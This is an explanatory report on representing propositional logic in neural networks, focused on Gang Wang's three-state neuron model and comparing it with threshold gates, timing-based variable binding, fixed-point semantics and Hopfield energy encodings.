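# Representing Propositional Logic Directly in the Neurons and Links of a Neural Network

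## Propositional logic, neural networks and the idea of a readable structure

Propositional logic studies how the truth of a compound statement depends on the truth of the simpler statements inside it. An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another along links. Some researchers have designed networks in which each neuron stands for a statement that can be true or false, and each directed link stands for an if-then relation between statements. Anyone who inspects the links of such a network should then be able to list the rules it holds. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at Taiyuan University of Technology in China, developed one of the most literal versions of this idea in papers from 2017 to 2021.

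### Propositions and rules

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the animal has hair". A proposition with no logical parts is an atom. A truth assignment maps every atom to true or false, so n atoms allow 2ⁿ truth assignments.

Connectives build larger propositions out of smaller ones. NOT A is true exactly when A is false. The other connectives needed here join two propositions, and a truth table shows the result under each assignment:

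| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false | true |

OR covers the case where both parts are true, and XOR ("exclusive or") rules it out.

The last column is the one that confuses people. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Semantics of Propositional Logic* illustrate this with a puzzle due to Wason. Every card on a table has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and someone claims that any card with an A has a 5 on its other side. Only cards showing an A or a number other than 5 can refute the claim. A card showing a 5 can't refute it, whatever letter is on the other side.

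This reading of "if" is called the material conditional, and it is weaker than the everyday word "implies". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) treats confusing the two as an error. If a particular animal has hair and is a mammal, then "if it has hair, it is a mammal" is true of that animal. But having hair implies being a mammal only if the conditional holds in every situation, including ones nobody has observed. Similarly, seeing two neurons active together once does not establish that the network holds a rule connecting them.

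A rule is an if-then statement with one or more conditions and a conclusion. The notation A, B → D means that if A and B are both true, D is true. A rule base is a set of rules. Two more terms come from the standard theory, set out in the *Propositions* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. A model of a rule base is a truth assignment that makes every rule in it true (not a machine learning model). A rule base entails a proposition if the proposition is true in every model of the rule base.

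Two rules from a small animal rule base in Wang (2021), in *A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations*, show how this works:

- hair → mammal
- mammal, predator → beast

The four atoms allow 16 truth assignments. The first rule excludes the four in which "hair" is true and "mammal" is false. The second excludes two more, in which "mammal" and "predator" are true and "beast" is false, leaving ten models. Adding the fact that the animal has hair leaves three models. "Mammal" is true in all three, so the rules and the fact entail it. "Beast" is true in two of them and false in the third, so neither "beast" nor its negation follows. Adding the fact that the animal is a predator leaves only one model, in which all four atoms are true. The middle stage, where "beast" is undetermined, matters for anyone designing a network because a conclusion that does not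 follow is not necessarily false.

### The threshold neuron

The simplest artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a number called a weight, adds the results together with one further number called the bias, and compares the total with zero:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

A single threshold neuron with two inputs can compute AND or OR, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. With both weights set to 1, a bias of −1.5 gives AND, because the total reaches zero only if both inputs are 1. A bias of −0.5 gives OR, because one input of 1 is enough.

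| x₁ | x₂ | Total with b = −1.5 | Output (AND) | Total with b = −0.5 | Output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Infinitely many other numbers would work. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use biases of −1 and 0 because their neuron fires only when the total is strictly above zero. More important for readability, the AND and OR neurons each have two incoming links with weight 1 and differ only in their biases. A drawing that shows only the links would therefore look the same for both.

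No single threshold neuron can compute XOR, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. The neuron would have to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b < 0. It would also have to fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. The neuron would then also fire when both inputs are 1, where XOR is false. The usual remedy is to add a hidden layer of neurons between the inputs and the output.

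Artificial neurons have been linked to logic since they were first proposed. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) noted that a nerve cell either fires or does not. They therefore treated its firing at a given moment as a proposition, with the cell's threshold and incoming connections determining how that proposition depends on others. In their nets, a single active inhibitory connection prevents a neuron from firing, and the wiring never changes. One example models an illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment. They specified when the "heat" neuron should fire (the heat receptor fired one step ago, or the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago), then built a net that meets this condition.

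McCulloch and Pitts proved that such a description exists for every net without loops, and that a net exists for every expression in a certain class. The class excludes expressions that are true when all their parts are false, because a neuron in these nets needs something to excite it. The nets can therefore represent "A and not B" but not "not B" alone. McCulloch and Pitts also remarked that any given expression has indefinitely many differently wired nets, so a designer who wants other people to read the wiring needs a convention for choosing among them.

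### Trained networks and their hidden neurons

Most neural networks since then work differently. Wang (2017), in *A Novel Neural Network Model Specified for Representing Logical Relations*, calls them numeric networks because they approximate a numerical function. The designer chooses the number of layers and neurons, replaces the hard threshold with a function better suited to gradual adjustment, and usually starts from random weights instead of setting them by hand. A training program then feeds in examples with known answers and measures the error in the output. Working backwards through the layers, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, which is called backpropagation. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the outputs come close to the correct answers.

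The designer gives the inputs and outputs meanings, such as a pixel for an input neuron or "malignant" for an output neuron. Training does not require the hidden neurons to have meanings, only to take values that help reduce the error. Jurafsky and Martin present a network that computes XOR with two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its total when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, so it outputs 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise, which is AND. The first computes x₁ + x₂, the number of true inputs. This number is useful for computing XOR, but it can be 0, 1 or 2, so it is not the truth value of a proposition. People chose the weights in this example, but a trained network learns its weights and may have millions of such neurons.

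The pattern of links doesn't show what a network has learned either. In the standard layered design, every neuron in one layer has a link to every neuron in the next, so the pattern is the same before and after training. It is also the same for a network that reads X-rays and one that grades loan applications, if their layers have the same sizes. What a network has learned is in the numbers attached to its links and neurons. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, attribute the opacity of neural networks to the possibly huge number of neurons. Researchers can sometimes find meaning in hidden neurons, but they have to search for it after training.

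### Facts in neurons, relations in links

Wang (2019), in *A Novel Neural Network Structure Constructed according to Logical Relations*, proposes a network in which neurons represent only "things", meaning objects or events, and the links between neurons represent only logical relations. Wang offers this as an improvement on earlier rule-based networks, where one neuron might represent a fact, another a logical operation and a third both. In Wang's model, a neuron can be in a true, false or unknown state, and no neuron represents AND or OR.

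The construction program stores the rule hair → mammal by creating a neuron for "hair", a neuron for "mammal" and a directed link from the first to the second. A person can read the rule back by following the link. This is simple with one rule, but it gets harder when a rule has several conditions that must hold jointly, or when two rules share a condition and their links interfere. Most of the mechanisms in Wang's model exist to handle those cases.

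Even if a network reaches the correct conclusion for every input, a reader may not be able to recover its rules from the wiring. Recovering them requires that different rule bases always produce different networks. Otherwise, the reader could not tell which rule base the builder started from.

The reader also needs labels. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* stresses that a computer has no access to the meaning a designer intends for a symbol. It can work only with the propositions the designer enters. Without the words "hair" and "mammal", the link shows only that one unnamed fact leads to another. Wang describes the 2021 network as interpretable "by self", which seems fair only for a reader who already has the labels and knows the conventions for neurons and links.

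Two unrelated designs are called "logical neural network". Wang used the term in 2021, both for the model described here and for logic-based networks in general. The earlier papers call the model PLDNN, for probabilistic logical dynamical neural network. In 2020, Ryan Riegel and colleagues at IBM published their own Logical Neural Networks, a design that, unlike Wang's, has neurons for the connectives. This report calls the two designs "Wang's model" and "IBM's LNN".

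### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Broadly, a designer can make a network understandable to people either by building it from parts that have a meaning from the start or by training an ordinary network and then applying a separate method to explain it. Wang argues for the first approach, motivated mainly by medical diagnosis.

Wang wrote in 2021 that neural networks in medicine had done well at recognising images, for instance in breast cancer, but had made few impressive advances in diagnosing from medical knowledge. Much of that knowledge takes the form of if-then rules. Roughly, one rule in a set on bone diseases is that if the patient is between 21 and 35, has pain at night and shows no reaction to anti-inflammatories, the disease is of the primary malignant type. A doctor about to act on this rule has good reason to want to know that the system holds exactly that rule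 and not a similar one. Wang's 2019 paper adds that patients present with many combinations of symptoms, and new symptoms appear as a disease gets worse, so programmers cannot provide for every case in advance. Wang therefore wants a network that can take on new rules as they arise.

Wang gives two reasons for not training an ordinary network and explaining it later. The first is that the brain has no separate organ that interprets it, so a network modelled on the brain should not need one. This is not very convincing, because nobody has read a doctor's rules from the doctor's neurons. Doctors explain their diagnoses in words, usually after reaching them, which looks much more like the option Wang rejects. The second and stronger reason is that an external explainer leaves the network itself as obscure as it was, which Wang compares to treating the symptom rather than the cause. The network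 still makes the decision, and an explanation produced separately can be wrong about how it did so.

Wang also holds that numeric networks are bad at logical reasoning because they are function approximators. That claim is less plausible now that systems built around trained networks produce proofs for open problems in mathematics. But the argument for a readable structure does not depend on it, because even if a network reasons very well, a doctor may have no way to check which rules it is using.

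If a network is designed to be readable, someone has to supply the propositions. Age and night pain already come in that form, but a scan comes as pixels, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that neural networks excel at exactly those patterns that are difficult to state efficiently in high-level symbols. Jurafsky and Martin say that a key advantage of neural networks is their ability to learn useful representations automatically, which a designer gives up by fixing the meaning of every neuron beforehand. In 2017 Wang suggested the model as a complement to numeric networks, a more modest claim than some in the later papers and easier to defend.

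## Neuron states as truth values

In Wang's model, a neuron labelled "hair" stands for the proposition "the animal has hair", and its state settles whether that proposition is true. There are three states:

| State | Name | How a neuron gets there | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positively activated | the input reports that the thing is so, or an excitatory link activates the neuron | true |
| −1 | negatively activated | the input reports that the thing is not so | false |
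| 0 | resting | the default | unknown |

In 2017 Wang borrowed the word "resting" from biology without giving it a logical meaning. In the 2021 paper, Wang gives it one, saying that a neuron that is not activated represents a thing whose state is unknown.

The third state lets a network hold a partial description. Four neurons have 3⁴ = 81 joint states, and only 16 of them give every atom a truth value. If "hair" is at 1 while "mammal", "predator" and "beast" are at 0, the state is consistent with eight truth assignments. All of this depends on the encoding map, which is the convention for translating states into truth values, and other designers have used different maps.

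### Why false differs from unknown

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, describe a small network whose neurons take only the values 0 (false) and 1 (true). It encodes the rules A → C and B → C and the fact A. One neuron stands for each atom, and a hidden neuron passes activity from A and B to C. B and C start at 1, while A and the hidden neuron start at 0. At the first update, the biases force A to 1 and B to 0. C drops to 0 for one step, because the hidden neuron started at 0, and then returns to 1. The network then stays in this state, with A true, B false and C true.

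The rule base entails neither B nor its negation, though, because it has two models, one with B true and one with B false. The network settles on the model with fewer true atoms, and its final state does not distinguish "B is false" from "nobody mentioned B".

The animal rule base shows why separate values for false and unknown can matter. One rule says that a bird is an ostrich if it cannot fly, has a long neck and long legs, and is black and white. Suppose someone reports a black-and-white bird with a long neck and long legs but doesn't mention flying. In Wang's model, the condition "cannot fly" requires the neuron for flying to be at −1. Because flying wasn't mentioned, the neuron is at 0, and the network draws no conclusion about ostriches. A network that used 0 for both false and unknown would classify the bird as an ostrich, even though a stork also fits the description.

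In medicine, the same slip would turn "nobody took the patient's temperature" into "the patient has no fever".

### Attributes with several values

Many attributes have more than two possible values. An animal in the Zoo dataset, which Wang used for testing in 2019, can have 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 legs. Wang's program gives each value its own neuron, so "legs" becomes six propositions, such as "the animal has no legs" and "the animal has two legs". The largest version of the dataset also has an attribute with seven values and another with three, so these three attributes take up 16 neurons. The other 17 attributes have two values each. There are 2¹⁷ × 6 × 7 × 3, or about 16.5 million, possible combinations, but the network only needs a neuron for each value.

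Representing the number of legs as six separate propositions loses the fact that the values exclude each other. A person who hears that an animal has four legs knows that it doesn't have two, but the neurons for "two legs" and "four legs" can both be at 1. To prevent this, either the program that enters the data sets the other five neurons to −1, or the rule base has to exclude each of the 15 pairs of values.

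The order of the values is lost too. Wang also tested the model on breast cancer records in which every attribute is a whole number from 1 to 10. With a neuron for each number, a score of 7 is no closer to 8 than to 1. A designer can keep some of the order by using ranges as propositions, as the bone disease rules do with "the patient is between 21 and 35", but then someone has to choose the cut-off points.

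### What a resting output means

In the 2017 paper, Wang sets out to prove that the model can reproduce the standard logic gates, small circuits that each compute one connective. The AND gate has two input neurons and one output neuron, joined by a composite link that acts only if both inputs are at 1, and then the output goes to 1. In the other three cases the output stays at 0, which Wang reads as FALSE. In the proofs for OR, NOT, NOR ("neither"), XOR and NAND ("not both"), Wang also reads an output that stays at 0 as FALSE.

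This conflicts with the definition of 0 as unknown, and the conflict recurs in later work. In 2019 Wang wrote that when the output of the XOR network is not activated, the network has reasoned that the thing will not happen. The 2021 paper defines resting as unknown but also gives an XOR example that counts a resting output as the correct answer.

An output of 0 can be read as "false" if it is the final output, but this causes a problem when the output feeds another gate. Suppose an AND gate has inputs A and B and output C, and a NOT gate connects C to D. D should be true whenever A and B are not both true. However, Wang's NOT gate is a single negative link, which acts only when C is at −1, not when C is at 0.

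| A | B | C (A AND B) | Does the link from C to D act? | D | Correct value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | false |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | no | 0 | true |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | true |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | no | 0 | true |

D stays at 0 in every row. The chain fails because C can reach 1 or stay at 0 but never reaches −1. Under the definitions, only a report from outside puts a neuron at −1. Excitatory links move a neuron to 1, and inhibitory links only stop an excitatory link from acting.

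The obvious repair is to convert a resting output to −1. C would then be at −1 in the last three rows, the negative link would act, and D would go to 1. The conversion would have to wait until the links into C had had time to act, or C would become false before A and B could make it true.

Even with the right timing, the repair works only if both inputs are known. If B is true and A is unknown, then A AND B is unknown. Its neuron, C, rests at 0, as it does when A is false, so conversion would set C to false in both cases. The model was supposed to distinguish unknown from false, but no later step can do so from C alone.

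### How the 2017 paper builds longer expressions

Wang's NAND gate computes the function that the failed chain was meant to compute, but without the intermediate neuron. Two negative links run directly from the inputs to the output, so the output goes to 1 if either input is at −1. This works because "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". The negation now applies to the inputs, which, unlike a computed result, can be at −1.

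The paper gives one longer example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT (x₃ AND x₄). Wang says that connecting the gates gives a network for this expression and that the result is easy to check, but omits the details. Whether the network is correct depends on which gates one connects. An AND gate for the first bracket and a NAND gate for the second half, joined by an OR gate, works because the OR gate's positive links depend only on whether each result is at 1. Following the expression literally, with an AND gate and then a NOT gate for the second half, gives the wrong answer in the nine of 16 cases where the first bracket is false and the second half should make the whole expression true.

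The gates therefore can't be connected arbitrarily, but they combine safely as long as no computed result feeds a link that needs −1. A designer can always meet this condition for a fixed expression by using standard equivalences to push every NOT inwards until it applies only to single atoms. Here this gives (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ OR NOT x₄, which needs only one output neuron.

### Assuming that what is not known is false

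Reading a resting neuron as false amounts to what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the available rules and facts do not establish as false. People often make the same assumption, as when a traveller concludes that there is no 4:15 train because the timetable doesn't list one.

The assumption suits a logic gate because a gate's definition is complete. An AND gate's output is true if both inputs are true and false otherwise, so once all the inputs are in, failure to reach 1 does mean false. A rule such as hair → mammal is weaker because it gives only one sufficient condition for being a mammal, and the animal rule base has another, producing milk. If the input is that an animal has no hair and produces no milk, the neuron for "mammal" rests at 0. This is correct because the same input could describe a male dolphin, which is a mammal.

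Suppose someone adds the rule "if an animal is not a mammal, it lays eggs". Its condition requires "mammal" to be at −1, but no other rule can put it there. The builder could replace "not a mammal" with "no hair and no milk", as in the NAND gate, but this is valid only if having hair and giving milk are the only two ways to qualify as a mammal. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to one proposition, and the network would derive that the dolphin lays eggs.

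New facts can also overturn conclusions that rest on this assumption, whereas in ordinary deduction, adding a fact to a rule base never cancels anything it already entailed. For example, if the network classifies the long-necked bird as an ostrich because nobody has reported that it flies, a later report that it does fly removes that conclusion.

A sensible version of the model would let the builder mark individual propositions as closed. A resting neuron would then mean "false" for an allergy when the list of allergies is complete, and "unknown" for an untested symptom. The marks would have to be visible in the network so that a reader could tell which meaning of 0 applied. IBM's LNN instead gives each proposition a lower and an upper bound on its truth value, so unknown and false are always different states.

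### The cost of one neuron per proposition

Propositional logic treats "the animal has hair" as a single unit, without separating the animal from the property, so the rule hair → mammal applies to one unnamed animal at a time. To represent facts about both Rex and Tom at once, the network needs separate "has hair" and "is a mammal" neurons for each animal, and a copy of the rule for each.

First-order logic avoids the copying by using variables, as in "for every x, if x has hair, then x is a mammal." To put such a rule into a network with one neuron per proposition, someone first has to replace x with each possible individual, which is called grounding. Grounding loses nothing in principle when the list of individuals is finite, but the number of neurons grows quickly when a statement relates several things.

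Gunn and Windridge, in *Revisiting direct neuralisation of first-order logic*, work out an example with 10 objects, 10 times and 10 places. Each proposition has the form "object i is in place x at time t", so there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 propositions, each with its own neuron. The network should also represent the condition that no object is in two places at once. This takes a single line in first-order logic, but grounding turns it into a long list of statements such as "object 1 is not in both place 1 and place 2 at time 1". The direct translation gives each of these statements a neuron that checks for the forbidden pair.

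Their formula gives 10 objects × 10 times × 10 places × 9 other places = 9,000 checking neurons, which they round to about 10,000. It counts each pair of places twice, once in each order, but there are only 45 different pairs, so 4,500 checking neurons would be enough. That is still four and a half times the number of propositions, just to check that no object is in two places at once. The network needs more neurons to ensure that each object is somewhere.

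A better design uses one threshold neuron for each object and time. It receives links of weight 1 from the ten place neurons and has a bias of −2, so it fires if two or more of those neurons are active. This takes 100 checking neurons instead of thousands and reduces the total to roughly 1,000. But, as with AND and OR, only the bias shows which condition the neuron checks. With the same ten links and a bias of −1, it would check whether the object is in at least one place.

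Wang's model has no neurons for connectives and would not need the checking neurons, but it would still need the 1,000 neurons for the propositions. Because no link sets a neuron to −1, the model cannot go directly from "the object is in place 1" to "the object is not in place 2".

Gunn and Windridge also object that grounding makes a network harder to read, because a person who inspects it finds a thousand unconnected rules where there used to be one general rule. If the network learns from data, each copy of the rule may have very little evidence behind it. Gunn and Windridge suggest making all the copies share the same weights, as image recognition networks do when they apply one pattern detector across a whole picture.

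### Propositional fixation

In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1987) called this weakness the "unary or even propositional fixation" of the neural networks he had seen. A unary statement is about a single thing, such as "this room contains a stove". The piece appeared in 1988 as a commentary on an article by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Its main example is a network that identified types of room from their contents. The network's inputs described one room at a time, so they could not express that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. McCarthy thought that including this fact might require an entirely different network.

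With grounding, Wang's model could identify a butler's pantry, but it would need more neurons and more copies of the pantry rule for each room added to the house. For ten rooms, it would need 360 neurons for propositions of the form "room 1 lies between rooms 2 and 3", and 720 copies of the rule, one for each way of choosing the pantry, the kitchen and the dining room.

McCarthy's wider concern was elaboration tolerance, his term for the ability to extend a representation to cover something new. His second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names can use the information immediately, surely without retraining thousands of connections. New facts and rules are also easy to add to Wang's model if they can be stated without variables. To add the rule that giraffes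 live in Africa, Wang adds one neuron and one link and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, replied to McCarthy's objection with a network that handles variables. They start with the fact "John gave Mary Book1". Activating three neurons for John, Mary and the book would not distinguish this fact from "Mary gave John Book1". If "Susan bought Car7" is added, the active neurons could also be read as saying that Susan gave John the car. The network therefore has to record who plays which role, which is known as the variable binding problem.

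Their solution uses the timing of activity. Each role has its own node: "giver", "recipient" and "object given" for giving, and "owner" and "object owned" for owning. Every active node fires once per cycle of about 10 milliseconds, in a pulse of about 1 millisecond. If John is the giver, the nodes for John and "giver" fire at the same moment in each cycle. Mary and "recipient" fire together at another moment, and the book and "object given" at a third.

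A rule consists of links between roles. To store "if x gives y an object z, then y owns z", the builder links "recipient" to "owner" and "object given" to "object owned". The node for "recipient" fires in time with the node for Mary, so after one cycle the node for "owner" does too, and the network has inferred that Mary owns the book. One cycle later, two more links, from "owner" to "seller" and from "object owned" to "object for sale", let the network infer that Mary can sell it.

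The rule appears only once, whoever the people are. With ten people and ten books, grounding would require 1,000 neurons just for propositions about who gave what to whom. The timing design needs three role nodes for giving, one node for the relation itself, and 20 nodes for the people and books. Adding an eleventh person takes one more node and no new rules.

A cycle has room for at most ten separate pulses, but Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimate that noise limits the network to about seven individuals at a time. They don't regard this as a weakness, because people also struggle to keep more than about seven things in mind. In its basic form, the network also can't hold two current facts about the same relation. If John gave Mary one book while Mary gave Susan another, "giver" would have to fire in time with both John and Mary, and the network couldn't match each recipient to the right giver.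 They outline an extension that allows several facts about the same relation.

This answers the charge of propositional fixation. A reader can still see the rules in the links, but can't identify the current facts from a list of active nodes, because "John gave Mary Book1" and "Mary gave John Book1" produce the same list. To tell them apart, the reader has to record when each node fires and work out which nodes fire at the same time.

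Shastri and Grannes, in *A Connectionist Treatment of Negation and Inconsistency*, later developed a model that stores both positive and negated knowledge. It can hold contradictory beliefs in long-term memory and detects the conflict only when both become active in the same stretch of reasoning and lie within a few inferences of each other. A neuron in Wang's model can't represent such a conflict because it can't be at 1 and −1 at the same time. If one source reports that a patient has a fever and another reports that the patient doesn't, the neuron can represent only one of the reports.

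## Directed links as implications

Activity in Wang's model passes along a link in one direction only, from the neuron at its start to the neuron at its end. A link that activates the neuron at its end is an excitatory link (in 2017 Wang wrote "exciting"). The two types differ in the state that triggers them:

| Link from A to B | Acts when A is at | Effect | Rule it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive excitatory link | 1 | B goes to 1 | if A then B |
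| negative excitatory link | −1 | B goes to 1 | if not A then B |

Neither type acts while A is 0. The link also has its own state, which is 1 while it acts and 0 otherwise.

Both types of link have the same effect on B, so no link can represent "if A then not B". To store "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, penicillin is not safe", the builder has to create a neuron for "penicillin is unsafe". That neuron and a neuron for "penicillin is safe" can then both be at 1.

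### The link and the truth table

A positive link from A to B looks like a picture of the conditional "if A then B", but its state does not match the conditional's truth value:

| A | B | "If A then B" | State of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | false | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | true | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | true | 0 |

The two agree only in the first row, because the link's state depends on A alone. The existence of the link represents the rule, and it does not change with the facts about a particular animal or patient.

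The link carries out one step of reasoning, modus ponens, which derives B from "if A then B" and A. The truth table also permits modus tollens, which derives not-A from "if A then B" and not-B. Suppose a rule base contains measles → fever. A doctor who trusts this rule and finds no fever can rule out measles. In Wang's model, "fever" goes to −1 but "measles" stays at 0, because the link does not work backwards. A second link would not help, since it would have to set "measles" to −1 and no link can do that.

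A negative link from A to B represents "if not A then B", which is equivalent to "if not B then A". The builder can therefore add a negative link from B to A so that the network makes both inferences.

If A is false or B is true, the rule implies nothing about the other proposition, so the link correctly does nothing. By contrast, *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes a common convention, the closed-world assumption, in which a network that holds the rule and receives 0 for A infers that B is about 0 too.

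Most networks built from rules also reason only one way, from premise to conclusion. In *Logical Boltzmann Machines*, Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue that modus ponens alone may not be enough for an application that also has to reason from a false conclusion.

In 2019 Wang also used one-way links to record which event follows which, for example that burning pyrite produces sulphur dioxide. This gives Wang a reason to make the links one-way, because a link that means "and then" should only run forwards, whereas the material conditional has no order in time. But an engineer who finds no sulphur dioxide would want to conclude that no pyrite has burned, and a one-way link doesn't allow that inference.

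### Chains and the fixed point

Links form chains because a neuron that one link activates can trigger the next link. Suppose a network holds hair → mammal and mammal → warm-blooded. If someone reports that an animal has hair, the first link sets "mammal" to 1, which triggers the second link and sets "warm-blooded" to 1. The network thus infers that the animal is warm-blooded without a direct link from "hair" to "warm-blooded".

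The theory of logic programming describes this process with an operator, T_P, where P is the rule base. Given a set M of true atoms, the operator returns the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in M:

T_P(M) = {B : P contains a rule A₁, …, Aₖ → B, and A₁, …, Aₖ are all in M}

A fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so the operator T_P returns it every time. Starting from the empty set, one applies T_P repeatedly until the set stops changing, which makes it a fixed point.

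Take the rules A → C and B → C and the fact A:

1. T_P(∅) = {A}, because only the fact has no conditions to meet.
2. T_P({A}) = {A, C}, because A → C now applies.
3. T_P({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process ends.

This is the rule base in the small threshold network of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, where the biases set A to 1 and B to 0 at every update. The hidden neuron, h, receives links of weight 1 from A and B, C receives a link of weight 1 from h, and both h and C have a bias of −1. If every neuron starts at 0, the network and the operator proceed as follows:

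| Update | A | B | h | C | Atoms true in the network | Same set as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | ∅ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | T_P(∅) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | T_P(∅) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, C | T_P({A}) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A, C | T_P({A, C}) |

The network needs an extra update because activity must pass through h. Odense and d'Avila Garcez allow for such delays by counting several network updates as one step. They prove that a network encodes a rule base if each such step matches one application of T_P, the network and repeated application of T_P both always settle, and the network has a state for every model.

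Wang's model needs only two positive links and no hidden neuron to represent the same rules. Once someone reports A, the link from A sets C to 1.

T_P replaces the old set instead of adding to it, which matters when rules form a loop. With A → B and B → A, applying T_P to {A} gives {B}, applying it to {B} gives {A}, and so on forever. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, rule bases without loops always reach a fixed point, but those with loops may not. In Wang's model this loop is harmless as long as A stays at 1 after someone has reported it, because A activates B and then nothing else changes.

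### Consequences that no link shows

The links show the rules, but their consequences have to be worked out. This is easy if all the links are positive. When T_P is applied repeatedly, starting from the empty set, each application adds at least one atom until the set stops changing, so a rule base with n atoms settles after at most n applications. The final set contains exactly the atoms that the rules and facts entail. A person can get the same result by tracing the arrows on a drawing.

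A network with negative links can fail to derive a consequence of its rules. Suppose one positive and one negative link both run from "diabetic" to "needs a kidney test". The patient either has diabetes or doesn't, so the two rules entail that the patient needs the test. But while "diabetic" is at 0, neither link acts, and the conclusion stays at 0. Wang's links have no mechanism for trying both possibilities and deriving the same conclusion from each, which the network would need to do to reach it.

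Martins and Vilela Mendes ran into a similar limit in *Neural networks and logical reasoning systems. A translation table*. They turn each rule into an inequality. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "if A then B" becomes b ≥ a, which, like the rule itself, fails only when A is true and B is false. Their network stores these values as connection strengths, not neuron states. It keeps the known facts fixed and adjusts the other values until all the inequalities hold. A rule with alternative conclusions, such as "if A then B or C", is just as easy to write, as b + c ≥ a, but they saw no elegant way to make the network do the reasoning by cases that such a rule requires.

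Supplying the missing mechanism would not remove the difficulty for arbitrary formulas. Thirty atoms allow more than a billion truth assignments. Deciding whether any of them makes a given set of formulas true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many scheduling and routing problems. Entailment is no easier, because a rule base entails B exactly when no assignment makes both the rules and "not B" true. In practice, programs called SAT solvers handle many very large formulas but fail on some much smaller ones. So even if a reader can see a network's rules at a glance, the network can't be expected to show everything that follows from them.

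### Links without a direction

If the inequality b ≥ a fails, there are two ways to repair it: raise b or lower a. Symmetric networks make use of both, because each link has the same weight in both directions. The best-known kind is the Hopfield network, whose neurons take the values 0 and 1. Each joint state x of the network has an energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σ θᵢxᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of linked neurons, where wᵢⱼ is the link's weight, and the second runs over all neurons, where θᵢ is the neuron's bias. The neurons are threshold neurons that update one at a time. No update raises the energy, so the network ends up in a state where changing any single neuron would not lower it.

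To store "A implies B", the builder needs an expression that equals 1 when the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. The rule is broken only when a = 1 and b = 0, so a(1 − b) works, which expands to a − ab. Matching these terms to the energy formula, −ab gives the link between A and B a weight of +1, and a gives A a bias of −1. B has no bias.

| Value held fixed | Neuron that updates | Its total | Result |
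|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B | 1 | B = 1 (modus ponens) |
| B = 0 | A | 0 − 1 = −1 | A = 0 (modus tollens) |
| A = 0 | B | 0 | tie |
| B = 1 | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | tie |

The same link now gives both inferences. In the last two rows, the two possible values have equal energy, and a threshold neuron outputs 1 when its total is zero. The rule allows that output but doesn't entail it, so a reader who sees B at 1 can't tell whether B had to be true. One way to find out is to hold B at 0 and check whether the energy can still reach its minimum, which would mean that B didn't have to be true.

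Adding the rule "B implies A" contributes b − ab, which makes the total a + b − 2ab, so the network has a single link of weight 2 and a bias of −1 on each neuron. Wang's model would have two separate arrows. In the symmetric network, entering "A implies B" twice would also produce a link of weight 2, and only the biases would differ (−2 on A and 0 on B).

With three rules, even the biases may not show which way the arrows point. The loop A → B, B → C, C → A has the energy a + b + c − ab − bc − ca. Reversing all three arrows gives the same expression, and so the same network. The two loops are logically equivalent, since each requires A, B and C to be all true or all false. But if the arrows recorded which event causes which, the network no longer holds that information.

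### Rules with penalties

Gadi Pinkas turned this connection between energy and logic into a general result. His penalty logic, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez summarise, gives each sentence a number for the confidence placed in it. A truth assignment's penalty is the sum of the numbers of the sentences it violates, and the models are the assignments with the lowest penalty. For example, if the sentences are "A or B" and "not B", only the assignment with A true and B false has a penalty of zero.

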